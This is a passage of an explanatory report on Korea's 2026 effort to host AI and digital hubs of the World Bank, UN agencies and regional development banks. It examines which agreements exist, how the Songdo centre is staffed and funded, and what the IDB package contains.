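# Korea's plan to host AI hubs of the World Bank, UN agencies and regional development banks

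## What Korea announced in April 2026, and what it hopes to gain

South Korea wants international organisations to open artificial intelligence (AI) offices in the country and run part of their work for poorer countries from there. In April 2026 Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, listed most of Korea's efforts to attract them. Koo said that the World Bank had already set up an AI hub in Korea, that six United Nations (UN) agencies, the Asian Development Bank (ADB) and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) had agreed to follow, and that Korea would ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) to join them.

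An "AI hub" here is an office, not a data centre, with staff who advise governments, train officials and prepare projects. The institutions on Koo's list differ a good deal, and their offices would too.

A multilateral development bank belongs to many states, which supply its capital. Their backing lets it borrow cheaply on the bond markets and lend the money on, mostly to governments, for things like power grids, schools and digital systems. It also gives grants and advice. The World Bank does this worldwide, the ADB in Asia and the Pacific, and the IDB in Latin America and the Caribbean. The EBRD began in 1991 with the formerly communist countries of Europe and has since expanded well beyond them. Korea is a shareholder in all four. The IMF instead lends to states that cannot meet their foreign payments and reviews its members' economic policies. It does not finance AI projects, but it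 could bring policy advice and training to Korea.

The term "UN agency" loosely covers the six organizations on Koo's list: the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, the World Health Organization, the World Food Programme, the UN Development Programme and the International Organization for Migration. Each of the first three has its own founding treaty, member states and budget. The two programmes answer to governing boards inside the UN system, which the International Organization for Migration joined only in 2016. None of the six can commit the others, so each must decide for itself whether to send people or money to Korea.

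### Koo's statement, clause by clause

Koo spent mid-April in the United States. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoon-cheol Visits U.S. to Promote Korean Economy* (2026), he was scheduled to leave on the evening of 13 April, hold a briefing for investors in New York on the 14th, and attend the finance ministers' meeting of the G20 group of large economies in Washington on the 16th and 17th, alongside the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. AI hubs were a small part of the trip. Asia Business Daily's report on his 15 April briefing for Korean reporters at the IMF's headquarters covered the growth forecast, the exchange rate and supply chains.

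Koo discussed the hubs in his meetings with the heads of the institutions. On 16 April, he told the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, about a plan to concentrate the AI and digital offices of the UN and the development banks in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). Financial News' *Koo Yun-cheol* (2026) gives the same account. Neither report includes the full list of institutions, but both help in judging how much substance there was to each part of it.

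The clause about the World Bank was true, because the bank had launched its Global Digital Knowledge Center in Korea in December 2025 (World Bank, 2025).

The clause about the UN agencies was looser. Korea and the six agencies had signed a letter of intent in Geneva on 17 March. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) describes the letter as outlining their "willingness to cooperate" on a hub, which falls short of an agreement to open an office in it.

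On 16 April, Koo and the IDB's president, Ilan Goldfajn, signed a memorandum of understanding on an AI hub. The two newspapers differ slightly here too. Financial News says the memorandum "includes opening" an office in Korea the next year, while Asia Business Daily says the two sides agreed "to pursue" one by 2027. The second wording is more cautious and fits better with what a memorandum usually is. The ADB's centre was also still to come, and Korea signed the agreement to help pay for it only in November.

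Korea had yet to ask the other two institutions, the IMF and the EBRD. Koo met the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, on 17 April. Asia Business Daily's *Attended the IMFC as Korea's Representative* reports that Georgieva showed strong interest in the plan and agreed to explore closer cooperation on AI skills in vulnerable countries. The article does not mention an IMF office. The EBRD was one of five development banks that joined a declaration on the hub on 21 May, according to Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*.

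"AI hub" has had three meanings in Korea's plans. In the March letter, the "Global AI Hub" was a joint centre with UN agencies. A month later, with Banga, Koo used the same name for all the UN and bank offices together. In July President Lee Jae Myung promised a "world-class AI hub", by which he meant data centres and the machines they would control. The name is best kept for the joint UN centre, because the banks' centres have their own agreements and funding, and one can open or fail without the others.

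### Who does what in Seoul

The finance ministry manages Korea's dealings with the banks. It acts for Korea as a shareholder, and its minister represents the country on the IMF's board of governors, so Koo would have dealt with the people he met in Washington anyway. Koo signed the IDB memorandum. In Seoul on 9 September, he also signed a letter of intent with the head of the African Development Bank for a Korea–Africa hub, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026).

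The science ministry and the prime minister's office take the lead with the UN agencies. Officials of the Ministry of Science and ICT signed the March letter, and the prime minister's office announced it. *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies* (Gokce, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok attended the signing during a tour of the United States and Switzerland to promote the bid. Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* traces the strategy to a directive that Lee gave two years earlier, when he was still a party leader.

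The division of responsibilities between the ministries is clear when there are agreements to sign but blurred otherwise. At the May declaration, Koo presented a plan for linking the participating organisations. In October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told ministers and vice-ministers from some 50 countries that a Global AI Hub would start soon and that development banks as well as international organisations would take part (박, 2026, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*, ZDNet Korea). The next day a World Bank summit on AI opened in Seoul, and press reports differ on which ministry was its Korean host. *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026), a story from the Yonhap news agency in The Korea Herald, names the science ministry, while 김 (2026), in *세계은행 AI·디지털 서밋 첫 서울 개최…160개국 900명 집결* for the news agency Newspim, names the finance ministry.

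By then Koo had left the finance ministry. Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il met Banga on 19 October and carried on with the plan.

### From a letter of intent to an open office

News reports on all these projects use words like "agreed", "launched" and "established", often long before an office exists. The type of document is a better guide to how far a project has progressed. A project usually goes through five steps between the first conversation and a working centre.

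| Step | What the parties settle | What it binds them to |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A shared wish to work towards an office | Normally nothing in law |
| Memorandum of understanding | Planned tasks, often with a target date | Usually nothing in law, though backing out costs more face |
| Host country agreement | Legal status, immunities, taxes, premises | Both sides, under international law |
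| Funding agreement, often for a trust fund | Amount, purposes, reporting | The donor to pay, the organisation to spend the money as agreed |
| Open office | Staff, premises, first projects | Leases and employment contracts |

The first two rows include the words "normally" and "usually" because whether a text is binding depends more on its wording and the intention behind it than on its title. In a 1994 dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. Officials who don't want to be bound therefore tend to write that the parties "intend" or "will seek" to do something, or add a line that rules out legal obligations.

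A memorandum is still worth more than a letter, because someone has had to work out what the office is for and when it might open, and both institutions have signed the result. When Korea and the IDB moved from a letter to a memorandum, Asia Business Daily called it an advance to "the implementation stage". That overstates a text in which the parties only agreed to pursue an office, but it was a real step. The May declaration set out a vision and a list of roles for the Global AI Hub. It may have helped politically, but unlike a letter or a memorandum, it is not a step in an organisation's commitment to opening an office.

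An international organisation cannot work freely if local courts can hear cases against it, the police can search its files or the tax office can claim part of its budget. The first legal step is therefore a host country agreement, in which the state gives up those powers over the organisation's premises and staff. In return, the state gets an institution that cannot easily treat its presence there as temporary. In Korea the agreement may also need the National Assembly's consent, which Article 60 of the constitution requires for treaties on important international organisations and treaties that impose a heavy financial burden. An organisation that already has an office in the country may be able to skip much of this. The World Bank placed its new centre under its existing Korea office.

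Money can come before or after the legal agreement. On 11 November 2026, Korea signed a trust fund agreement with the ADB to support the running of an AI centre and related development projects. In a trust fund, a donor gives money to an international organisation, which keeps it separate from its own budget and spends it on agreed purposes. The centre did not yet exist, and 오 (2026), in *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원*, also for Newspim, describes it as still to be set up in Korea. A project can therefore be further along the scale for funding than for premises.

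After the March letter, Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026) made the same point about the UN agencies. Korea had "not yet secured a UN AI institution" and would now have to match its diplomacy with law, funding, a plan for the host city and institutional trust. No document records that trust, but an agency that doubts its host can go years without moving beyond a letter, and without breaking any promise.

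### What Korea hopes to gain

Officials usually start by citing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. When the World Bank launched its Korean centre, it said that nearly a third of the world was still offline and that fewer than 1% of people in low-income countries used generative AI tools. Korea has an unusual claim to be able to help, because it was itself a poor recipient of aid within living memory. Choi Ji-young, a deputy minister at the finance ministry, said at the launch that the digital industry had helped Korea "avoid the middle-income trap", in which growth stalls after a country leaves poverty, as it has in many countries. Choi wanted to share that experience through the bank. In April Koo and Banga also discussed an AI campus in Korea for young people from developing countries.

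Lee Hyoung-il gave the fullest version of this argument on 20 October 2026, to about 900 people from some 160 countries at the World Bank's summit in Seoul. He said that Korea was working with six development banks on a hub that would bring their AI centres together, and that its goal was "to ensure no country or individual is excluded from the benefits of AI". The finance minister called the result a global "AI basic society".

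The phrase comes from domestic politics. President Lee has long promoted a "basic society", an idea that grew out of his earlier proposal for a basic income. Lee's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a speech to business leaders that the presidential office posted on 24 July, defines an "AI Universal Basic Society" as one that better secures every citizen's fundamental rights, from education to healthcare, and leaves nobody behind. In it, he also promised to help other countries adopt this philosophy. Three months later, the finance minister gave a speech that applied the promise to countries instead of Korean citizens. That promise is much harder to keep, because Korea can't legislate for other countries and can only offer them help.

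The second reason is standing, and Korean officials are open about it. In September 2025, Koo argued that Korea's strength in physical AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, gave it "ample potential" to attract a UN headquarters for AI (Asia Business Daily, *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul*, 2025). A month later he told a business summit that winning the IDB's office would make Korea "a true hub for AI", according to Asia Business Daily. In a release for the opening of the World Bank's centre, the finance ministry (기획재정부, 2025) described the bank's choice of Korea as international recognition of the country's strength in digital technology and AI, and said it expected Korea's role and standing as a global leader in the field to grow. It also noted that the bank had appointed its first Korean vice-president in 2024. Korea wants posts as well as offices. In Washington, Koo asked the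 Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender based in Beijing, to involve more Koreans in its work.

Korea also hopes the plan will bring business to its companies. Koo told Banga that it should grow into a platform for Korean AI technology and companies to expand worldwide. After the IDB signing, a Korean official told Asia Business Daily that the government expected Korean companies to take part in the bank's projects.

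A hub could plausibly help Korean companies win business, but indirectly, because a development bank's office does not award the contracts. The bank lends to a government, which runs a tender under the bank's rules, and companies from many countries may bid. A hub works at an earlier stage. In its release on the World Bank's centre, the finance ministry lists early research, technical assistance, policy advice and training, and calls the centre an incubator for all of the bank's digital and AI projects. A Korean company close to that work would hear of projects early and meet the officials who will later do the buying. It would still have to win the tender, and the World Bank's rules generally bar a company that drew up a project's specifications from supplying it. Neither Koo nor the official put a figure on the commercial gain.

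President Lee linked aid and trade most openly in his San Francisco speech. Most of the speech is about Korea's own industry, and it presents the country as a supplier of memory chips and the place that adopts AI fastest. Lee mentioned the Global AI Hub in one sentence, in a part about expanding the AI market worldwide. He said there that support for developing countries should not "merely involve narrowing the AI divide" but should also be an investment that trains people and creates new services and markets, with tools that suit each country's language, culture and industry.

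On this view, the first and third reasons are the same, and often they may be. When a Korean company builds a working health system in a country's own language, both benefit. But a hub's staff will also have to advise governments on what to buy, and sometimes the best advice will be to buy a product from outside Korea, or nothing at all. A development bank has to give its borrower that advice even if the host country is paying for the office.

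## The World Bank's digital and AI centre in Songdo

Only the World Bank's hub had opened of those on Koo's list in April 2026. It also owed the least to Koo's plan, because the project predated the government he served in. On 6 December 2024, Kim Beom-seok, then first vice-minister of finance, and Anna Bjerde, the bank's managing director of operations, announced in Seoul that they intended to set up a joint centre, according to the World Bank's *Sharing the Republic of Korea’s digital transformation with the world* (2024). President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three days earlier and later lost office over it. Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed and inherited the project.

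The centre was launched a year later, on 1 December 2025, at a hotel in Seoul. About 100 people from some 80 public bodies, companies and other institutions attended, according to the finance ministry (기획재정부) in *세계은행 글로벌 디지털 지식센터 한국에 개소* (2025). Sangbu Kim, the bank's vice-president for digital, gave one of the opening speeches, and the head of FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, sat on the panel.

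### Eight people in an existing office

The centre is in Songdo, a business district that Incheon built on land reclaimed from the sea. It is a unit within the World Bank's country office, which has existed in its present form since 2013. A World Bank brochure gives the centre's address as the 37th floor of Boo Young Songdo Tower 2, and the bank's *Republic of Korea* page lists the same floor and telephone number for the country office.

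The centre is small, with a staff of eight according to the finance ministry's release. The whole Korea office had 34 people in May 2026, according to *Korea’s Knowledge Partnership with World Bank Group*, a set of slides by Allford (2026), then the bank's country manager. Of these, 26 worked for the part of the bank that lends to governments, five for the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies, and three for the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risk. Allford doesn't say whether the 26 included people at the new centre.

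The centre belongs to the World Bank's vice-presidency for East Asia and the Pacific, one of the departments that manage the bank's work by region. Sangbu Kim's digital department, which covers the subject worldwide, has a say in which projects the centre supports but does not run it. This arrangement is slightly at odds with the word "global" in the centre's name. A request from Kenya, for example, would normally go first to staff in a different regional department, who have their own budgets and preferred advisers. The centre can still help them, and the bank says it should, but it will have to persuade colleagues who report to a different vice-president.

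Units like this are common at the World Bank. The ministry's release mentions one in Singapore for infrastructure and cities, one in India for water, one in Saudi Arabia for competitiveness and one in Austria for financial technology and e-government. Songdo's remit is wider than Austria's, but e-government is also one of its three themes. This overlap weakens the claim, made by both the ministry and the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund's *World Bank Global Digital Knowledge Center Opens in Korea*, that Songdo has the bank's only digital think tank.

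### Where the money comes from

Korea funds digital work at the bank through a trust fund. Allford lists a Korea–World Bank Partnership for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence among Korea's funds at the bank, and a "Digital TF" among the funds that the Songdo office hosts. Allford doesn't state in the slides that this fund pays for the centre, but its purpose and location make that very likely.

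Korea is the fund's only donor, so it alone negotiates the fund's purposes with the World Bank. This is convenient for both sides while they agree, but there are no other donors to make up the shortfall if a future Korean finance minister loses interest and cuts funding.

Neither Allford nor the launch papers state the size of the fund. The larger of two older Korean funds at the bank, the Korea–World Bank Partnership Facility, gives some idea of what is usual. It supports many kinds of development work. The World Bank reports that Korea put $488 million into it over the bank's financial years 2014 to 2023, or about $49 million a year, and agreed to a second phase of $140 million for 2024 to 2027, or $35 million a year, a drop of more than a quarter. A new fund for digital work and AI therefore does not by itself mean that Korea is giving the bank more in total.

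The other fund, the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund, is a better guide to the size of a single grant. It began in 2011, covers digital development among other things, and has spent $128 million on more than 230 activities, an average of a little over half a million dollars each. If the Songdo centre's grants are similar, one could pay for a good study, a team of consultants for a year or a trial in a few clinics, but not a national identity system. This is why the link to the bank's loans matters so much.

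### From a request to a pilot

The fullest account of the centre's method is *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center*, a set of slides that Jieun Choi, a senior economist at the bank, presented in May 2026. Together, the slides and the launch papers show how a request moves through the system. Suppose a government has asked the World Bank for a loan to give every citizen a digital identity.

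The request first goes to a project team, the bank's staff who prepare the loan with the government. The Songdo centre makes no loans itself. The team can ask it for two kinds of help early on, when the government may not yet know which agency should hold the data, what the law must say or whether people without smartphones could use the system.

The centre gives advice through what the bank calls Programmatic Advisory Services and Analytics, an ongoing programme of studies under one plan. It produces toolkits and research for general use, and provides technical help within the bank's work in particular countries. For an identity system, this might mean reviewing the draft law or comparing designs.

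The other is a grant, which Choi divides into innovation grants and implementation grants, both tied to loans that the bank is already paying out or preparing. According to a World Bank brief (2025), innovation grants go to pilot projects chosen by competition, and the bank wants pilots it can later expand. The finance ministry says that an internal committee from the bank's East Asia and digital departments picks the projects, but does not mention a seat for the Korean government. Choosing projects internally gives the bank some protection against a donor that wants to favour its own companies.

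The next step is to bring Korean expertise to the project. The public partners Choi lists include the Personal Information Protection Commission, which could advise on privacy law, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which could test the system's security. The National Information Society Agency has long experience with e-government. Choi also mentions partnerships with companies and an "AI solution depository", presumably a catalogue of products for project teams to choose from. The centre has a staff of eight, so it will mostly match requests with experts who work elsewhere.

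If the pilot goes well, the loan pays for the national system, which the government buys through a tender. If it goes badly, the government finds out after spending only a grant, before it borrows the rest of the money.

Most of this method is older than the centre. The World Bank's *KoDi* page describes an earlier Korea Digital Development programme, under which Indonesian officials visited Korea to study digital identity and Fiji received help with cybersecurity. Every grant from the Partnership Facility also involves a Korean institution. The centre adds a permanent staff for digital work and its own grant competition. That could make a difference, since a study visit without money for a next step often produces no further work.

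The centre's weak point is that the help it offers may not match what borrowers need. The money and most of the experts come from one country, and one of the partners on Choi's list, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, exists to promote Korea's IT industry. A project team that asks the centre for help will probably be offered Korean solutions first. This needn't be a bad thing. Korea's e-government agencies are among the most experienced in the world, and borrowers are free to ignore their grant-funded advice. Open tenders also limit what a Korean company can gain from an early introduction.

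In its launch release, Korea's finance ministry said it hoped the centre would help Korean digital standards spread around the world. If a country builds its identity system to a Korean standard, Korean suppliers will start with an advantage in tenders for every later part, even if the tenders are fair, because they already know the standard. A borrower would benefit from asking at the pilot stage, when changing the design is still inexpensive, whether other suppliers can work with it.

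### How much of the work is AI

Koo called the centre an AI hub. Readers can roughly test that label against the finance ministry's examples, in its December 2025 release, of what the centre would do.

| Theme | Examples from the ministry's release | Does the work need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Broadband and data networks, cheaper devices and data, open markets, rules for handling data | No, but AI needs most of it |
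| E-government | Digital identity, payments and data exchange, online services in farming, health and education, cybersecurity and privacy | Not to begin with, though AI could improve many of the services |
| Digital economy | Digital tools for small firms, e-commerce, work through online platforms, technical skills | Only in part |

Nearly everything in the middle column could have been part of a development bank's programme in 2015. None of it involves training large models or running the data centres they need.

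There is still a reasonable case for the AI label. A clinic cannot use an AI system to read X-rays without a reliable internet connection, and a farm ministry cannot offer forecasts for individual fields if nobody has collected the data. For many low-income countries, a realistic AI strategy would begin with cables, electricity and records. On that view, the centre does work that AI requires, even where no AI is involved yet. But the same argument would make almost any broadband project an AI project. "A digital development centre with a growing interest in AI" would be a more accurate description, though a less impressive one.

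The bank began emphasising AI in its descriptions of the centre before the term appeared in the centre's name. In its brief of December 2024, the bank called the project a "Digital Knowledge Center" and did not mention AI. By 21 November 2025, ten days before the launch, it said the project had AI "at its core". The launch release, the World Bank's *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025), put AI "at the heart of every initiative". The centre nevertheless opened as the Korea–World Bank Global Digital Knowledge Center. The words "AI and" were added to the name some time in the following months, and Choi used the new version in May 2026.

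The three themes were the same before and after the renaming. Choi's slides describe AI both as the core of the work and as a "cross-cutting enabler" of the three themes, which is a more modest role. The new name also follows a wider trend at the bank. Its annual Global Digital Summit became the Global AI and Digital Summit in 2026, and Allford's slides use both "Digital Development" and "Digital and AI" for what looks like the same field of work. The renaming is therefore weak evidence that work in Songdo had changed. The real shift took place during 2025, while the two sides were still planning the centre, and a list of its first grants would show how far it went.

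### The first months of work

Choi's slides also give the clearest picture of the centre's progress by May 2026, half a year after the launch and a few weeks after Koo's statement. The bank was still hiring, and the figure of eight staff in the ministry's release was a target. The centre's call for innovation grant proposals was still open, so it had probably not awarded any grants when Koo spoke. "Already set up" was true of the centre as an institution, but it had little work to show yet.

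For the rest of 2026, Choi listed a Cybersecurity Academy with the Korea Internet & Security Agency in July, and an AI Academy and the bank's summit in October. The summit took place. The two academies and the grants appear in Choi's slides only as plans, and Choi gives no countries or sums for the grants. The study visits and the work in Fiji belong to the earlier programme, not to the new centre.

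In December 2025, an opinion piece in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, called the centre a "high-stakes experiment" for Korea and the bank. It argued that Korea had succeeded as a borrower but still had to prove itself as a donor, and that it needed more visible successes. That standard is fair, but meeting it will take time. A pilot takes months to prepare and often a year or more to run, and the loan that follows takes longer still. The absence of results in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether the method works, though it would be harder to excuse if it lasted until the end of 2027.

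### The summit of October 2026

The World Bank held its third digital summit in Seoul from 19 to 22 October 2026, following those in 2024 and 2025. It was the first outside the United States, according to 박. The World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026) page lists the finance ministry and the science ministry as the Korean hosts.

It was also the largest of the three, according to the finance ministry's figures in The Korea Herald. Ministers and vice-ministers met on the first day at the Grand Hyatt. 박 counts more than 50 countries at that meeting, including Mongolia, India and Kenya, while Edaily's *[포토] 과기정통부-세계은행, ‘글로벌 AI·디지털 서밋’ 개최* (2026) puts the number at more than 60. Two days of policy discussions followed. For the last day, the organisers planned visits to Korea's state water company and a large university hospital near Seoul, so that foreign officials could see Korean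 systems in use.

The bank built its programme around jobs. It expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to reach working age over the next 10 to 15 years, and it wants AI to create work for them. It places much of its hope in "small AI", the term the World Bank's *Global AI and Digital Summit 2026* (2026) page uses for tools that suit local needs, use local languages and work with poor connections. Ajay Banga was due to discuss the idea on 20 October with Nigeria's digital minister and the heads of two data companies, one of them Korean. The bank had arranged a small-AI hackathon for 3 and 4 October and planned to invite the winning teams to present their work in Seoul.

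In a speech to the visiting ministers, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented Korea's three "megaprojects" in chips, AI data centres and AI for robots and other machines. Korea is strongest in these industries, but few low-income countries will buy much from them soon. The bank has in mind something closer to a phone app for farm advisers that works offline in Hausa, and Korean companies have no obvious lead in making one. If the Songdo centre follows the bank's idea of useful AI, its Korean partners may have to adapt a good deal.

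Bae and Sangbu Kim co-chaired the ministers' meeting, whose theme was "from vision to implementation". It covered wider digital access, AI in the public sector and the growth of local AI industries. The delegates discussed infrastructure, skills, privacy and reliability, and agreed that countries should cooperate more closely so that developing countries and vulnerable groups do not miss out. 박's report from that day describes this as a shared view and mentions no signed declaration, funding pledge or list of projects.

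The centre's role in the summit is unclear. In May Choi had listed the summit among the events at which the centre would bring experts together, but neither the bank's summit page nor 박 mentions the centre. Its staff may well have helped to organise the summit, since one of the hosts employs them and another funds them, but the invitations went out in the name of the bank and the two ministries.

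When Banga met Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il on 19 October, they discussed digital matters and also how Korean nuclear technology could give developing countries a stable supply of electricity. For Korea, a reactor contract would be worth far more than anything an office of eight people could bring in. The World Bank had lifted its long-standing ban on financing nuclear power only in June 2025.

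## The Inter-American Development Bank's AI hub

The IDB's hub began as part of a larger deal between the bank and Korea. On 27 October 2025, Koo and the bank's president, Ilan Goldfajn, signed a letter of intent at the Conrad hotel in Seoul, where both were attending a business summit for Korea and Latin America. The letter covered closer cooperation on AI, critical minerals and energy. The two sides announced the deal as a package marking twenty years since Korea joined the bank, and they listed the hub first.

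Korea is too small a shareholder to steer the IDB. It has 0.004% of the votes, the same as China, while the United States has 30% and Japan 5%, according to the Ministry of Economy and Finance's *구윤철 부총리, 미주개발은행(IDB) 총재 면담* (2025), a release on the signing. Any influence Korea has comes from the money it gives for agreed purposes and from the Koreans on the bank's staff, and an office in Korea could increase both. In an interview for The Korea Times' *IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul*, Goldfajn counted 42 Koreans working in the IDB Group and 62 former employees back in Korea, nearly half of them at the finance ministry, so the ministry has first-hand knowledge of the bank it negotiates with.

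### From "as soon as possible" to 2027

Accounts of the hub that day differed in how certain they made it sound, even between the English and Korean versions of the same speech. In the English text of his speech to the summit, published in the Ministry of Economy and Finance's *구윤철 경제부총리 겸 기획재정부장관, 제7차 한-중남미 비즈니스 서밋 개회사 발표* (2025), Koo promised, "We will establish IDB AI Hub in Korea." In the Korean version, which the ministry issued with it, he promised to attract an IDB "AI cooperation office", which leaves the decision with the bank. According to the release on the signing, the two sides planned only to pursue a hub on the basis of the letter. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok, who met Goldfajn on the same day, spoke of the hub as already "launched". Goldfajn could not give an opening date and told The Korea Times that the bank wanted to move as soon as possible.

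The memorandum of April 2026 set a target of an office in Korea by 2027. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced a site, director, staff size or opening month. The city is also uncertain, because the IDB's announcement of the package placed the hub in Seoul at one point and simply in Korea at another, and newspaper accounts of the memorandum mention only the country.

The latest news about the site is Lee Hyoung-il's October 2026 plan to bring the AI centres of six development banks together. The Korea Herald names only the World Bank, but the IDB is very likely also among the six, since it had already signed a memorandum. If Korea wants the centres close to each other, the IDB may have to wait to choose a location until the government decides where the others will go.

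The IDB also has more to arrange than the World Bank did. According to the IDB Group's *2025 Partnership Report*, the bank has its headquarters in Washington and offices in its 26 member countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, but its only other offices are in Madrid and Tokyo, so it has no Korean office to house a new unit. The legal arrangements may be easier than they look, because the bank's founding agreement already obliges every member to grant it legal status and immunities. But the hub still needs rented office space, staff and a decision on which department in Washington the staff will report to.

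The Songdo centre launched a year after it was announced, and it had an existing office to move into. At a similar pace, the IDB could plausibly open its hub by the end of 2027, but an opening early that year would be surprising if the hub has no site yet.

### Which money is for the hub

Besides the hub, the package has four parts, and only one of them includes money for the hub. Press reports on the package often mention the hub and $300 million together, which makes the hub look much better funded than it is.

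| Part of the package | Published size | What it pays for or does | Money for the hub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Korea Fund at the IDB | $20 million in new grants | Technology and innovation, including the hub's launch | Yes, but the share is unpublished |
| Joint lending by the Export-Import Bank of Korea and IDB Invest | Up to $300 million over five years | Finance for private-sector projects in Latin America and the Caribbean | No |
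| Credit-substitution guarantees | None | More IDB lending to the public sector | No |
| Jobs for Koreans at the IDB Group | 15 posts in a first recruitment round | Careers at the bank, including senior ones | No |

So the hub has a claim on part of $20 million. The IDB approved $17.4 billion of loans and other development financing in 2025, nearly 900 times as much, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The grant can still be useful, because a small office needs only millions and advice costs little compared with the loans it can improve. But the bank mentions only the hub's "launch", and neither side has published a plan for who will pay the rent and salaries in the fifth year. If the hub relies on grants from one government, it will depend on its host as the Songdo centre does.

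In August 2026 the bank approved a $600,000 grant from two Korean funds for a Korea–Latin America forum on trade and innovation, according to the IDB's *2026 Korea-LAC Trade & Innovation Forum* (2026). The money is for business networking, joint investment, supply chains and training. According to the project page, the grant builds on the package, but the page does not specify whether it comes out of the new $20 million. The IDB classifies the project as "export and investment promotion", so the grant is further evidence of progress on the package but not on the hub.

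A memorandum between the Export-Import Bank of Korea and IDB Invest covers the $300 million. They signed it on 24 October 2025, three days before the letter of intent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export-Import Bank of Korea Signs $300 Million MOU with IDB Invest*. The Korean lender is a state bank that finances the country's exports and investment abroad, and IDB Invest is the part of the IDB Group that finances companies. At its full size, the plan would average $60 million a year. Under a separate agreement, also for $300 million, the same Korean bank would help finance infrastructure projects alongside the IDB's own loans.

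Korea was financing Latin American infrastructure on a larger scale well before anyone proposed an AI hub. In 2023 it expanded one co-financing facility to nearly $2 billion, and Korea and the bank had already allocated almost half of that by the time of the package. Its trust funds at the bank have paid for more than 600 pieces of technical work, including smart-city projects in Brazil and better internet connections in Honduras. The hub would give this existing cooperation a permanent base and would cost very little compared with Korea's other financing.

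### How a guarantee lets the bank lend more

The guarantees could turn out to be the largest part of the package. They address a limit on every development bank, which can lend only as much as its capital supports. The IDB borrows cheaply because it has the highest possible credit rating. To keep that rating, it needs enough capital, meaning money from its members and past profits, to absorb losses if borrowers stop paying. A risky loan requires more capital than a safe one. Once the bank has committed all its capital, it can ask its members for more, which usually takes years, or find someone to share the risk of its existing loans.

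In a credit-substitution guarantee, another government takes on some of that risk. Suppose the IDB has lent to a government with a poor credit record, and Korea promises to repay part of the loan if that government doesn't. For that part, the bank depends on Korea's credit as well as the borrower's. Korea is much less likely to default, so the bank can hold less capital against the loan and use the difference to support new loans. The borrower still owes the IDB the full amount, and Korea pays nothing unless the borrower stops paying.

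An example with invented round numbers shows how the sums work. The IDB has a loan of $100 million to a risky borrower and must hold $70 million of capital against it. Korea guarantees the whole loan. The bank now needs only $10 million, because both Korea and the borrower would have to fail before it lost anything, and $60 million of capital becomes free. If new loans to safer borrowers need $20 million of capital for every $100 million lent, the bank can make another $300 million of loans:

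new lending = guarantee × (*b* − *k*) ÷ *n* = $100 million × (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.20 = $300 million

Here *b* is the capital the bank needs for each dollar lent to the original borrower, *k* is the capital it needs once Korea has guaranteed that dollar, and *n* is the capital it needs for each dollar of new lending. In this example, Korea's guarantee allows new loans worth three times the amount guaranteed. If the new loans needed only 15 cents of capital per dollar, they could total four times that amount.

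The IDB gives the same range for the real instrument, three to four times the amount of the guarantee. Under the formula, if the bank used the freed capital for loans as risky as the first one, *n* would be 0.70 and the $100 million guarantee would support only about $86 million of new lending. A high multiple therefore depends on guaranteeing the loans that use the most capital and then making loans that use much less. That makes sense for the bank, but the extra money may not go to the weakest borrowers.

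The risk to Korea is small, because governments in financial trouble usually keep repaying development banks, which may be the only lenders they have left. But Venezuela stopped repaying the IDB in 2018. If Korea had guaranteed $100 million of those loans, it could have had to pay for them, so a guarantee can cost money even when officials present it as a way to help at no cost.

Neither side has published the size of the Korean guarantee. The IDB called it an "offer" in October 2025, and on the same day Koo told the summit only that they would "discuss new financing mechanism". The IDB Group lists the guarantees in its report on 2025 without an amount. The bank expects a guarantee from Denmark, Norway and Sweden to support about $800 million of energy lending, which at the bank's own ratio implies a guarantee of roughly $200 million to $270 million. It has also bought $300 million of cover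 on its loans to two governments from seven private insurers, with a multiple of up to four, according to nl4worldbank's *IDB Completes Credit-Risk Insurance Deal with Private Sector to Enhance Lending Capacity*. The method therefore works, but it is still unclear whether Korea will use it. A guarantee of $100 million would be enough to match or exceed the whole joint facility with the Export-Import Bank.

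The bank plans to direct the extra lending to AI, digital systems, energy and critical minerals, where its strategy matches the Korean government's priorities. None of it would go to the hub, but if the hub prepares projects in those fields, the guarantee could help ensure there is money to carry them out.

### Help for Latin America, or a way in for Korean companies?

Goldfajn and Koo described the hub's purpose differently. Goldfajn wanted to match Korean technology with Latin America's needs and to recruit Korean talent. According to the Korea Times, the hub should help spread AI in farming, energy supply and food production. Koo told Goldfajn that the hub would play a large part in bringing Korean AI and digital companies into the Latin American market, and asked the bank to keep helping with this. *DPM Koo Meets with IDB President Ilan Goldfajn* (2025), the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund's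 English summary of the ministry's release, presents support for those companies as the hub's purpose.

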